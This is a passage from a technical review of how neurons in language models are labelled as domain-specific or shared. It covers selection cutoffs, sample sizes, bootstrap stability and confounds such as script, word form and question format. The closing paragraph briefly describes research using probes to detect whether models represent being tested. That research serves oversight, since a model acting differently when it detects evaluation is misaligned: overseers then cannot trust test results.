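Here z₁ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, such as "86 + 15 =", and z₂ is its activation on the alternative, "86 + 16 =". L measures how strongly the model favours the original's correct answer over the alternative's, and the derivative is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, and the derivative is 0.1, the neuron's estimated contribution is 0.15. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and L is sensitive to that activation. The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only approximately true.

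They calculated this at the last token of each prompt, summed the results over each task's examples, and selected the neurons with the largest positive totals. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets for each pair of tasks and averaged it over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The last column below shows the similarity that random sets of the same size would have.

| Neurons selected | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Ratio | Overlap, random sets |
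|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | .03% |
| .1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | .05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | .5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Tasks from the same domain overlap more than tasks from different domains at every cutoff. To check this, the researchers shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, and the real difference was well outside the shuffled range at each cutoff (p < .0001). But a reader who saw only the first row would probably describe the domains as separate, and one who saw only the last would describe them as mostly alike.

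Han, Andreas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the falling ratio. The strongest neurons may be more specialised than the weaker ones added at looser cutoffs, and any two sets must overlap more as they grow. The second reason explains very little here, because subtracting the 2.6% expected by chance in the last row leaves 11.5% and 7.6%, which only raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. The weaker neurons therefore do seem to serve more domains.

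A ratio is also hard to interpret without its cutoff. The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that failed nearly all the reasoning tasks, and got a ratio of 2.7. That is higher than the large models' 2.1 with 1% of neurons, but far lower than their 4.3 at the cutoff used for GPT-2. At that same cutoff, the large models' ratio ranged from 2.7 for physical reasoning to 9.9 for language.

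Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in six mixture-of-experts models. Their score combines a neuron's activation, the length of its output vector and the weight the router gives its expert. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the same percentage of neurons for each group. Overlap here is the share of one set that also belongs to the other, and the ranges cover the six models.

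| Neurons selected | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Exclusive to one group | Exclusive if sets were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 46.5–63.5% | 92% |
| 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 28–40% | 60% |
| 12.5% | 63–76% | 22–31% | 19–25% | 34% |

Two samples of the same kind of text share more neurons than samples of different kinds, in every model and at every cutoff. But the fraction of a group's neurons that are exclusive to it falls by more than half between the first row and the last.

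Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a neuron in one group's set is exclusive only if it is missing from the other eight, which becomes less likely as those sets grow. If each set were a random fraction r of the neurons, the exclusive share would be (1 − r)⁸, which gives the last column. Adding more groups would also lower the exclusive share, even if the new groups came from splitting one subject. Zhou and colleagues split medical text into free-form and multiple-choice versions (see "Surface tokens and formatting"), so a neuron that responds to both counts as non-exclusive, although both are medicine.

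Specialisation can seem to weaken or stay fairly stable at looser cutoffs, depending on whether we compare overlaps by their ratio or their difference. In Zhou and colleagues' models, same-group overlap is 5–6 times different-group overlap at 1% selection, but only 2.5–3 times at 12.5%. The difference between the two overlaps changes much less, from 42–55 percentage points to 40–48.

### Shared by output instead of activity

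*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines "shared" in a way that fits none of the four senses above. The study covers ten human values, such as security and achievement, and compares how a model expresses a value without special instructions with how it does so when instructed to prioritise that value.

For each value, they computed one direction for instructed expression and one for uninstructed expression. Each direction is the difference between the model's average internal vector over responses that expressed the value and its average over responses that did not. They then found an axis that captures what the two directions have in common, and a second axis, at right angles to the first, that captures how they differ. One end of the second axis represents uninstructed expression and the other represents instructed expression.

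The researchers projected each neuron's output vector onto the plane containing these two axes, kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections, and gave each one the label of the closest direction if that direction was within 30°. "Shared" therefore describes a neuron's weights and what it would contribute if active, so a neuron could be shared in this sense without ever activating.

To test these settings, they kept the top 1%, 15% or 30% of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and allowed angles of up to 15°, 30° or 45°. The number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929, but at every setting, shared neurons outnumbered those specific to uninstructed expression and those specific to instructed expression. The definition does not guarantee this result, because each label covers the same range of angles. If the projections pointed in random directions, the three groups would be about equal in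 size.

The comparison is more convincing than the labels of individual neurons. Han, Lim and colleagues used an automated method to describe the text that each neuron responds to. Only 8.7% of neurons had a recognisable connection with values at the strictest size cutoff, and 5.0% at the loosest. The groups had different effects, however. Amplifying the shared neurons in this model raised its average score on a six-point values questionnaire by 1.44 points, compared with 0.39 for neurons specific to uninstructed expression and 0.86 for those specific to instructed expression. In a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score.

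### Comparisons survive better than counts

All three studies suggest that a comparison, such as "maths tasks share more neurons with each other than with language tasks", can hold at every cutoff, even though the number of shared neurons, the percentage that are exclusive and the label of a particular neuron can all change with the cutoff.

Suppose a neuron ranks in the top 0.5% for maths and the top 4% for code. If we select the top 1% of neurons for each domain, it is exclusive to maths, but if we select the top 6.25%, it is shared. Loosening a rank cutoff can turn an exclusive neuron into a shared one but never the reverse, because a neuron that has entered a set stays in it. The label "exclusive" at a strict cutoff therefore doesn't show whether the neuron missed the other domains' cutoffs narrowly or by a long way.

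We could separate these cases with two cutoffs, labelling a neuron maths-specific only if it ranked in the top 1% for maths and outside the top 12.5% for every other domain. The neuron in this example would then have no label, as would other borderline cases. We would label fewer neurons, but small changes in either cutoff would be less likely to move a neuron directly from "specific" to "shared".

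Zhou and colleagues also tried requiring a clear margin, selecting only neurons whose score for one group of text was at least twice their score for any other. Between 10% and 24% of neurons qualified, depending on the model. On new text from the same sources, 75–85% of them had the same top group, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The top group changed for the other 15–25%, but this is still good evidence that many individual preferences are repeatable.

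Comparisons can also fail at extreme cutoffs. Kargaran and colleagues found that removing very large sets of neurons from CodeLlama sometimes harmed its performance on other programming languages more than on the language the neurons were labelled for. A researcher has to test a range of cutoffs to know whether a comparison holds.

### Ways to justify a cutoff

A fixed percentage is the most common cutoff. It makes every set the same size, so overlaps are easy to compare between categories and models. But the size of the set is not evidence of how many specialised neurons the model has, as with Tang and colleagues' 1%.

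A cutoff based on shuffled category labels protects against false positives, but with enough prompts, even tiny preferences can pass it. The shuffle also has to match the claim being made. Han, Andreas and colleagues shuffled the domain labels of whole tasks, which tests whether domains differ in general, but not whether any particular neuron's label is justified.

The choice of random baseline can make a large difference too. In Qwen3, one of the models Zhou and colleagues studied, two samples from the same group of text shared an average of 66% of their selected neurons when 6.25% of neurons were selected. Random selection from a whole layer would give an overlap of 6.25%. But the selected neurons are concentrated in certain experts, partly because the router sends more of a group's tokens there. If we select the same number of neurons from each expert as before, but choose them at random,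 the expected overlap rises to 38%. The real overlap is still much higher, but more than half of it could come from the choice of experts.

Another approach is to choose the cutoff that gives the most similar sets of neurons across two samples of text. Used alone, this favours loose cutoffs, since two sets that contain every neuron are identical. Correcting for chance doesn't fully remove this bias. If we rescale Zhou and colleagues' same-group overlaps so that random sets score 0% and identical sets score 100%, agreement still rises from 50–68% when 1% of neurons are selected to 57–73% when 12.5% are. Neurons that respond strongly to all text tend to be selected in both samples, but they don't help to distinguish one domain from another.

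The gap between same-group and different-group overlap is a better guide because it increases with both repeatability and specificity. Among the cutoffs Zhou and colleagues tested, the gap was largest at 3.125% in four models, at 6.25% in one and at 1% in another. However, in five of the six models the gap varied by less than 5 percentage points across the cutoffs tested, so it gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

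A cutoff can also take account of uncertainty in each neuron's score. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how far a neuron's contribution points in the same direction as the whole block's output. They average this over many token positions and rank neurons by the lower end of a credible interval for the average, instead of by the average itself. With a weak prior and plenty of data, the score is approximately

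average − 1.65 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the contributions and n is the number of positions. Negative results count as zero.

Suppose one neuron has an average contribution of .30 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while another has an average of .25 and a standard deviation of .5. With 100 positions, the first neuron scores zero and the second scores about .17. With 10,000 positions, they score about .27 and .24, so the first neuron ranks higher. The rule therefore penalises variable neurons when there is little data, but the penalty almost disappears with a lot of data. The rule also treats positions as independent, but tokens in the same prompt are related, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula implies.

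A neuron that scores high on maths may also score high on other text, so Wang, Liu and colleagues add a filter. They run the same ranking on a reference set of other text, exclude the neurons that rank highest there, and then select the highest-ranked remaining maths neurons, up to a chosen number per layer. This directly removes neurons that are shared in the sense of meeting both cutoffs. However, the researcher must also choose how many reference neurons to exclude, and a larger number removes more neurons that mainly serve maths but also respond to other text.

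They check the result by suppressing the selected neurons, and report that this harms the target ability more selectively than suppressing neurons chosen by gradient-based methods. They also report that their scores take about a hundredth of the computation those methods need. An effect on the model's behaviour justifies a set of neurons better than any property of the scores, but it doesn't identify one correct cutoff. Suppressing a larger set usually does more damage to both the target ability and other abilities, as Han, Andreas and colleagues found when they repeated their ablations at each cutoff (see "Whether removing or training the labelled neurons bears out the label").

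The safest way to support a claim about how a model is organised is to report results over a wide range of cutoffs. This usually takes little extra computation, because once every neuron has a score, the overlap at another cutoff can be calculated without running the model again. The results should include the chance level at each cutoff and both the ratio and the difference between overlaps, since the two can give different impressions. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model still needs a single list of neurons, so their cutoff should depend on whether it is worse to include a neuron that other abilities need or to miss one that matters to the target.

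## How many prompts, and which ones

A cutoff is applied to a neuron's measured score, which can be far from its score on many prompts if it was measured on only a few. Using more prompts reduces this error but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix.

### Too few tokens

Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens in maths, code and law alike, and we record 100 independent tokens from each. The chance that it is active at least once in a given category is 1 − .99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. The chance that it is active in exactly one of the three is

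3 × .634 × .366² ≈ .25

About a quarter of such neurons will therefore look perfectly specific, with a LAPE of 0, although they have no preference. The table shows how the problem shrinks with more tokens. The last column gives the average LAPE for neurons that are active at least once, and the correct value is 1.10.

| Tokens per category | Average number of activations | Chance of activity in exactly one category | Average LAPE |
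|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 25% | .58 |
| 300 | 9 | .7% | .95 |
| 500 | 15 | .01% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 30 | under one in 100 million | 1.06 |

LAPE is too low in every row because chance makes the counts uneven, and uneven counts have a lower entropy than even ones. For a rarely active neuron with N activations across K categories, the average shortfall is roughly

(K − 1) / 2N

With three categories and 30 activations, this is .03. The approximation is poor when there are only a few activations.

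The shortfall depends on the number of activations, so it differs greatly between neurons in the same sample. With 100 tokens per category, it is about .52 for the neuron above and about .003 for a neuron active on half of all tokens. A LAPE ranking based on a small sample therefore favours rarely active neurons, which is another reason for an activity floor. With the 100 million tokens per language that Tang and colleagues used, the effect is negligible, because even a neuron active on 1% of tokens would be active about a million times in each language.

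### Picking the highest scores

Researchers usually select the neurons with the highest scores, which are the scores that chance is most likely to have inflated. If 100,000 neurons have no preference and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 4.4 standard errors above zero. For a standardised difference with n prompts per group, one standard error is about √(2/n), so the highest score would be about 1.4 with 20 prompts per group, .62 with 100 and .28 with 500. With 100 prompts per group, the top neuron with no preference would therefore score higher than D (.51) and B (.40) in our example, but lower than A (1.70).

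Selecting neurons by their scores also exaggerates real preferences. Suppose the true standardised differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of .30. With 20 prompts per group, the sampling error has a standard deviation of .32, and the selected neurons' scores on new prompts will average only 47% of their original scores. With 500 prompts per group, they will average 96%.

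The solution is to select neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another. The second set must not have informed any of the researcher's choices, including the cutoff, the layer and the way of editing the neurons. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output reduced the number of loops from 13 to 0 in the 128 responses used to choose the edit. In 96 new responses, the same edit fixed five loops but caused three others, reducing the total only from 6 to 4. These numbers are too small to show that the edit is useless, but the first result clearly overstated its effect.

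New prompts from a different source are a harder test than new prompts from the same source. Wang, Liu and colleagues selected neurons using one set of Python problems, MBPP+, and tested them on another, HumanEval+. Suppressing five MLP neurons per layer lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 74.3% on MBPP+ and from 83.5% to zero on HumanEval+. The neurons affected more than the problems used to select them, but the two results differ too much for either to be a good estimate of the effect on "code" in general.

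### Tokens from the same prompt

The calculations above treat tokens as independent, but tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and often the same words. Suppose our neuron is active in only 5% of prompts, on 20% of the tokens in each, which is still 1% of tokens overall. If we record 20 prompts of 50 tokens per category, the chance that a category contains none of the prompts that activate the neuron is .95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that the neuron is active in exactly one category, and so looks specific, is then back to 25%, whereas the table puts it close to zero for 1,000 tokens per category. Longer prompts wouldn't help, but 100 prompts per category would reduce the chance to about .01%.

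A large token count can therefore make an estimate look more precise than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues got 98,560 token positions from the 378 MBPP+ problems, about 261 per problem, and calculated their uncertainty as if the positions were independent. If all the positions in a problem carried the same information, the true standard error would be about 16 times as large. The real factor is probably between 1 and 16.

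More positions per prompt can still be useful. When Wang, Liu and colleagues selected neurons using only the first token of each answer, suppressing those neurons left accuracy on MBPP+ at 70.4%. Accuracy fell to 3.2% when they used every token. They attribute the gap to the number of observations, but the first token of an answer is probably also a poor sample of code, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more positions from the effect of having more representative ones. When they varied the number of problems, the selectivity of the damage fluctuated across small and medium sets and was highest with all 378 problems.

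The simplest way to allow for related tokens is to treat the prompt as the unit when calculating uncertainty. An edit by Lazaridis and colleagues to another Gemma model cut loops by 16.7 percentage points on new responses. The 95% interval was 8.3 to 25.0 points when they treated the 96 responses as independent, but −2.1 to 49.0 points when they accounted for the responses coming from only six prompts.

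Prompts can also be related to each other, like those that Wilam built from eight basic forms of each Python element. Resampling the forms accounts for this, but eight is a small number to resample. For 33 of the 188 elements, the intervals were still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5.

### Margins of error and resampling

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured match between a neuron and a concept can be from the true match. Their theory applies to any kind of input, although all their experiments with real networks use vision models. With n independent items, the measured value is within r of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The formula for r depends on the measure:

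- **Accuracy**, the share of items on which the neuron is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent: r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
- **AUROC**, the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random item with the concept than to one without it: r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n), where ρ is the share of items with the concept.
- **IoU** (intersection over union), the Jaccard similarity between the items that activate the neuron and the items with the concept: r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2u), where u is the number of items in at least one of the two groups.

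At 95% confidence, accuracy measured on 1,000 items is within .04 of its true value. AUROC is within .09 if a third of the items belong to the category, but only within .43 if 1% do. If 50 items either activate the neuron or belong to the category, IoU is within .19. These are upper bounds on the error, so typical errors are smaller. Precise estimates of AUROC and IoU require enough items that are relevant to the category, and adding thousands of unrelated ones helps very little.

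Accuracy has the smallest margin but can be a poor measure for rare categories. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept appeared in 0.1% of items and the neuron was active on 90% of those. The neuron's accuracy was 95% because it was also active on many other items, while a neuron that was never active would have been 99.9% accurate.

Yan and colleagues also account for choosing the best of many concepts for a neuron, by dividing δ by the number of concepts. The same correction applies to choosing the best of many neurons for a category. With 100,000 neurons, the margin for accuracy roughly doubles, from .04 to .09. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this increase takes about four times as many items.

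To measure how stable a label is, they use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the labelling on the new dataset.
3. Do this many times (they use 100) and count how often each label comes up.
4. Report the most common labels that together account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs.

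For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the most common label came up in an average of 79% of runs with one labelling method and 67% with another. For a second classifier, ConvNeXt, the average was only 28% with the first method. Repeated runs add fairly little computing time because they can reuse the network's activations. In one test, 100 runs added about 30%.

For language models, it makes sense to resample whole prompts within each category. Suppose neuron D's measured frequencies are .52 on maths and .48 on code, each with a standard error of .03, and the cutoff is .50. D would be labelled maths-specific in about 56% of runs, shared by maths and code in 19%, unlabelled in 19% and code-specific in 6%, so it would take all four labels to cover 95% of runs.

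However, the bootstrap can only reuse the data we have. If a neuron happened to be active only on our maths prompts, it will be labelled either maths-specific or inactive in every run, even if it is equally active on code and law in general.

### Why some rankings settle quickly

Wilam found that his profiles needed few prompts. For 31 Python elements, he compared the profile from a subset of the prompts with the profile from all 720. The cosine similarity reached .99 after a median of 56 prompts and a maximum of 120.

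The smaller sample is part of the full set, so this doesn't mean that 56 prompts give a profile within 1% of the truth. The labels are also less stable than the profile as a whole. For the `for` loop, the profiles from two full sets had a similarity of .984, but only 87% of the selected neurons were the same.

Lazaridis and colleagues got a very different result. They made six recordings of looping responses in each of two Gemma models, and ranked the neurons in one layer by how much each supported or opposed the repeated text. For recordings from the same prompt, the average rank correlation was only .056 in one model and .122 in the other. The top 100 neurons overlapped by 10% and 21%, which is low for a list of important neurons but well above the 1% or less expected by chance.

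Much of the gap could come from averaging, because each Gemma ranking uses a single response while Wilam's profiles average over dozens of prompts. If two recordings correlate at .056 and their errors are independent, the averages of two sets of 56 such recordings should correlate at about .77.

The two studies also measure different things. Wilam measures a neuron's response to controlled prompts, while Lazaridis and colleagues estimate its effect on the probability of a particular repeated token. The models in the Lazaridis study wrote their own text and got stuck repeating different phrases. Requests for episodes of *Firefly* often ended with the model repeating "The Message", and those for *The Wire* with "The Detail". Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore reflect real differences between loops.

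A rank correlation gives every neuron equal weight, including thousands with scores near zero whose order is mostly noise, whereas large values have much more influence on a cosine similarity. Fifty-six prompts may be enough for Wilam's profiles, but that is not a general rule for labelling neurons.

### The choice of categories

Specificity is relative to the categories compared. Mondal and colleagues point out that LAPE depends on the set of languages, and they computed it for two sets. One contained English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and the other English and nine Indian languages.

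Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in languages with a Latin alphabet and 0.5% in all others. If the first set of languages includes five that use the Latin alphabet, the neuron's LAPE is 1.63. If English is the only one in the second set, its LAPE is 0.41. The neuron would look widely shared in the first set and specific to English in the second, and adding prompts would not resolve the disagreement.

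The 90th-percentile rule of Mondal and colleagues doesn't depend on a comparison set because it uses one language at a time, but a score that uses only French text can't show that a neuron is specific to French. The comparison set is part of what the label means, so a study should always report it with the label.

Splitting a category has a similar effect. If we divide maths into algebra and geometry, and neuron A is active on 60% of tokens in both, its LAPE rises from .51 to .96. With a frequency cutoff of .50, A changes from specific to shared, although its behaviour is the same.

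A broad category can also hide differences within it. Wilam treated the Python word `for` as one element in ordinary loops and another in comprehensions, which build a list or similar collection in a single expression. The two uses shared only 25–27% of their selected neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two draws of the loop prompts. A researcher who combined both uses in one "`for`" category would find different neurons depending on how many prompts contained each.

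### The mix within a category

A neuron's activation frequency for a category is the average of its frequencies on each kind of text in that category, weighted by each kind's share of the tokens. Suppose a neuron is active on 70% of tokens in equations and 10% in word problems. If equations and word problems each supply half of the maths tokens, the neuron's maths frequency is 40%. If equations supply 80% of the tokens, it is 58%. With a cutoff of 50%, the neuron counts as a maths neuron only in the second sample.

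More prompts would make each figure more precise but would not narrow the gap between them. With 10,000 independent tokens, the second sample would give .58 with a 95% margin of about .01, which would still be the wrong figure for an even mix.

Wilam measured how much the mix of prompts affects his profiles. He had logged how each prompt was generated, so he could recompute a profile as if features such as nesting had occurred in different proportions. The profile moved by a median of 2.34 noise units, where one unit is the difference between two draws of the prompts. Only 4 of the 188 elements moved by less than one unit.

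A target set and its control can also differ in what else their prompts contain. For the Python statements `for` and `with`, the two sets differed in which other statements they included. When Wilam adjusted the control prompts to match, the profile moved by 2.95 units for `for` and 5.50 for `with`. The selected neurons stayed the same for `for`, apart from ordinary sampling noise, but only 77% stayed the same for `with`.

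Reweighting can correct a known imbalance, but it makes the estimate noisier because the result depends more heavily on fewer prompts. If we have 800 prompts with equations and 200 with word problems, and weight the two groups equally, the estimate is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted prompts. Wilam's adjustment for `for` and `with` relied on only a fifth to a third of the prompts, and the selection of neurons became less repeatable.

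Reweighting also can't replace missing text. Every control prompt for Python's `while` statement contained a comparison, such as `x < 5`, but only 69% of the target prompts did. No weighting could reproduce that proportion, so the only solution was to write new prompts.

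## Surface tokens and formatting

Imbalances like the missing comparisons in Wilam's `while` prompts are hard to avoid when the categories are whole domains or languages. Code has more brackets and indentation than law, Hindi and English use different scripts, and exam questions often come with lettered options. A score shows only that a neuron responds differently to the categories, so a neuron that responds to vocabulary, script, punctuation or layout rather than subject can still get a domain label.

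Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on every opening bracket and 0 on every other token. If opening brackets make up 8% of tokens in code, 4% in maths and 1% in law, the neuron's domain share for code is .08/.13, or .62. This passes the .60 cutoff of Armstrong and colleagues, so the neuron counts as a code neuron, although it has nothing to do with programming as such.

### Script and word order

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tests whether language neurons respond to a language or to its script. The experimenters took the same sentences in many languages and romanized those in non-Latin scripts, spelling the same words in Latin letters. They then used the LAPE entropy score to select neurons separately for the native and romanized versions in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A neuron that responds to Hindi as a language should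 appear in both Hindi sets.

Most neurons were not shared between the native and romanized sets, whose Jaccard similarity was typically below .3. The romanized sets had close to zero similarity with the English set. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set.

Shuffling the words in each sentence, which keeps the tokens but destroys the grammar, changed the sets of selected neurons much less. The similarity was often above .7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The selected neurons therefore depend far more on which characters appear in the text than on its grammar.

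The paper describes the native and romanized sets as almost disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of the range. If two sets are the same size, each shares 46% of its members with the other at a Jaccard similarity of .3, and 82% at .7.

The larger models translated romanized text fairly well, but their native and romanized sets still had little in common, so a failure to understand romanized text doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the smallest Llama model, the similarity stayed low throughout, peaking at about .3 in the middle layers. Tokenization may therefore not fully explain the difference either, although different scripts produce different tokens and so the first layers are bound to differ.

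The choice of LAPE matters more because script is one of the sharpest differences between languages, so neurons that respond to script will tend to fill a list of the lowest-entropy neurons. A neuron that responds to Hindi in either script could have a weaker preference for one language and miss the cutoff. The study therefore shows what LAPE selects, but it doesn't rule out script-independent language neurons in the models.

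Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found much less dependence on script when he didn't select for language. Serbian readers use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets about equally often, and text converts from one to the other almost letter for letter. Karne gave Gemma 3 models 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts and compared the sparse autoencoder features active on the last token. The feature sets for the same sentence in two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of .58, compared with about .54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script and .28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts.

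These results are compatible with the romanization study. Karne counted every active feature, many of which probably represent what a sentence is about, while LAPE selects only the small minority of neurons that best separate languages. Serbian is also a favourable case, because a model has probably seen plenty of it in both scripts but is unlikely to have seen much machine-romanized Chinese.

Neurons that track script can still matter to the model. In the smallest Llama model, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* replaced the activations of some Hindi neurons with their averages on English text. The model switched to fluent English when these were neurons selected only for native-script Hindi, but perplexity on Hindi rose by only 5% when they were neurons selected for both scripts. In a separate test, zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before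 and after shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.8, compared with about 1.1 for neurons it selected only before shuffling and for random neurons.

Surface cues include the surrounding text as well as the token at a neuron's own position. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that nouns activated the features for their own language less strongly when the nouns came at the end of a sentence in another language.

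### Words and their meanings

Vocabulary can mislead even when all the prompts are in one language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares the similarity of MLP activations for two uses of words that share only a spelling, like the two senses of "bank", and for two that share only a meaning, like synonyms. The researchers used 407 words with at least two clearly different senses and recorded activations at the word itself. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared spelling produced more similar activations than a shared meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average cosine similarity was .117 for a shared spelling and .076 for a shared meaning.

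The researchers also looked for neurons in GPT-2 that detect a word's form. These neurons respond about equally strongly every time the word appears, and more strongly than they do to other words. For 67.3% of them, the standardised difference in response between the word's two senses was below 0.5, which the researchers count as not distinguishing the senses. Only 0.1% had a difference above 2, their criterion for being selective for one sense.

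Both percentages depend partly on the definitions. Requiring a steady response to every use of a word favours neurons that ignore its meaning, and a standardised difference of 2 is a very strict threshold. Neuron A in our example, an obvious maths neuron, scores 1.70, although its spread is measured differently. The comparison between spelling and meaning doesn't depend on either choice, so it is the stronger evidence.

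Suppose a neuron responds to the word "derivative" regardless of the word's meaning. If the maths prompts contain the word and the law prompts don't, the neuron will look specific to maths. If we add copyright cases about derivative works to the law prompts, it will look shared, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Similarly, a neuron that responds to "function" may count as shared by maths and code even if it only detects the word.

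This problem is probably worst in early layers. Across GPT-2's layers, the advantage of spelling over meaning fell from .74 to .29, measured as a fraction of the full range from unrelated words to the same word with the same meaning.

Wilam's Python comparisons separate a token from its grammatical role. `for` loops and comprehensions share only about a quarter of their carriers, far fewer than two draws of the loop prompts do. The two uses of `if`, as a statement and inside an expression, share 27%, so Wilam concludes that the carriers don't simply follow the token.

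The carriers don't depend only on the role either. The model's tokenizer has one token for a `for` at the start of an unindented line and another for an indented `for`, and the two have unrelated input vectors. Loops written with these two tokens share 49% of their carriers, while two samples of loops written with the same token share about 84%. Across the twelve Python constructs that have separate indented and unindented tokens, the overlap between the two forms ranges from 44% for `match` to 71% for `try`.

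Neither comparison fully isolates its target. Wilam subtracts each neuron's response to the same token in other roles before he selects carriers, which removes much of what loops and comprehensions would otherwise have in common. The quarter therefore understates how much the raw responses depend on the token. Indented loops in his prompts are also inside functions or methods, while unindented ones are not, so context could explain some of the difference between the two tokens.

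### Multiple-choice questions

Two sets of prompts can also cover the same subject in different formats. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice and free-form versions of chat, maths, medicine and Chinese text. Averaged over their six models and four selection cutoffs, the neuron sets for the two versions of the same content overlapped by 35%. The neuron sets for two samples of the same content in the same format overlapped by 67% for multiple choice and 61% for free-form text.

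The table uses their other results to give a fuller comparison. It averages over the same models and cutoffs and counts Chinese as a subject. It also counts code as free-form text, which raises the figure for repeated free-form samples from 61% to 62%. The last row is derived from their overall average across all pairs of groups.

| What two samples have in common | Overlap, free-form | Overlap, multiple choice |
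|---|---|---|
| Subject and format | 62% | 67% |
| Format only | 15% | 21% |
| Subject only | 35% (one sample of each format) | 35% (one sample of each format) |
| Neither | 13% (one sample of each format) | 13% (one sample of each format) |

Random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 6%. Sharing a subject therefore raises the overlap considerably more than sharing a format does. But format still affects the overlap, so a researcher who compared multiple-choice maths with free-form law would mistake the effect of format for a difference between maths and law.

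The drop from 61–67% to 35% isn't all due to format, because the two versions came from different datasets. The multiple-choice maths set, for instance, included general science questions. A cleaner test would use the same questions in both formats.

Multiple-choice questions create a problem for scores based on a neuron's effect on the answer, because a neuron that promotes the letter "B" will score highly whenever "B" is correct, whatever the question is about. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, encountered this problem when they looked for neurons that help Llama-2-7B answer questions in six school subjects and six languages. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct letter and grouped the highest-scoring neurons for each question.

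They dealt with the neurons that kept reappearing in two steps. First, they multiplied each neuron's score by

log[C / (c + 1)]

where C is the number of questions and c is the number whose group contains the neuron. With 552 questions, a neuron in five groups gets about 3.5 times the weight of one in 150. Second, they removed any neuron that appeared in more than 30% of the groups, calling these "common neurons". When they checked which tokens some of these neurons promote, they found words such as "and" and "to", the names of months, punctuation marks, and the option letters B and C.

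The second step, removing common neurons, made the selection more specific. When Chen and colleagues set the neurons selected for a school-subject question to zero, the probability of its correct answer changed 5.6 times as much as for unrelated questions. The ratio was 1.8 when common neurons were kept in the selection. For language questions, the ratio was 36.0 without common neurons and 8.5 with them. Even after this step, pairs of subjects shared 35–49% of their neurons, while pairs of languages shared 2–13%.

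A frequency rule like this removes every widely used neuron, including any that help with reasoning in all subjects, so it can't show that a neuron is a formatting neuron. The effect of the 30% cutoff also depends on the number of categories. No subject supplied more than 18% of the questions, so a neuron that helped with every biology question and nothing else would be kept. With three equal categories, a neuron that helped with every question in just one category would appear in 33% of the groups and be removed.

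### Ways to control for surface form

The most direct way to control for a token is to show the model the same token in another role, as Wilam does by putting the word "for" in comments and strings. This works well when the target has a characteristic token. But a domain has thousands of characteristic words, so a researcher could test only the most frequent ones, for example by checking whether a supposed maths neuron also responds to "derivative" in a copyright case.

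Giving every category the same template removes differences in layout. Chen and colleagues used three templates and shuffled the order of the options so that their results wouldn't depend on one wording or one letter. But matching the format can make categories look more alike than they are. If all the prompts are multiple choice, a neuron for option letters will be active in every category and count as shared. This may partly explain why different subjects in Zhou and colleagues' study overlapped more in multiple-choice form than in free form.

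A crossed design avoids choosing one format by combining every subject with every format. Suppose a neuron has these mean activations:

| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.0 | .2 |
| Law | .8 | 0 |

The neuron responds mainly to the multiple-choice format. The difference between formats is 0.8 for both subjects, while the difference between maths and law is only 0.2 within each format. Comparing multiple-choice maths with free-form law adds these differences together, and the total of 1.0 looks like a strong preference for maths.

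*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies whether models represent that they are being tested. Researchers often investigate this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Test questions usually have a rigid format and ordinary requests don't, so the study uses a crossed design that also includes conversational tests and ordinary requests rewritten as test questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reviews this work, probes trained in the usual way mainly tracked format, but training on pairs that separated format from context recovered a real signal.

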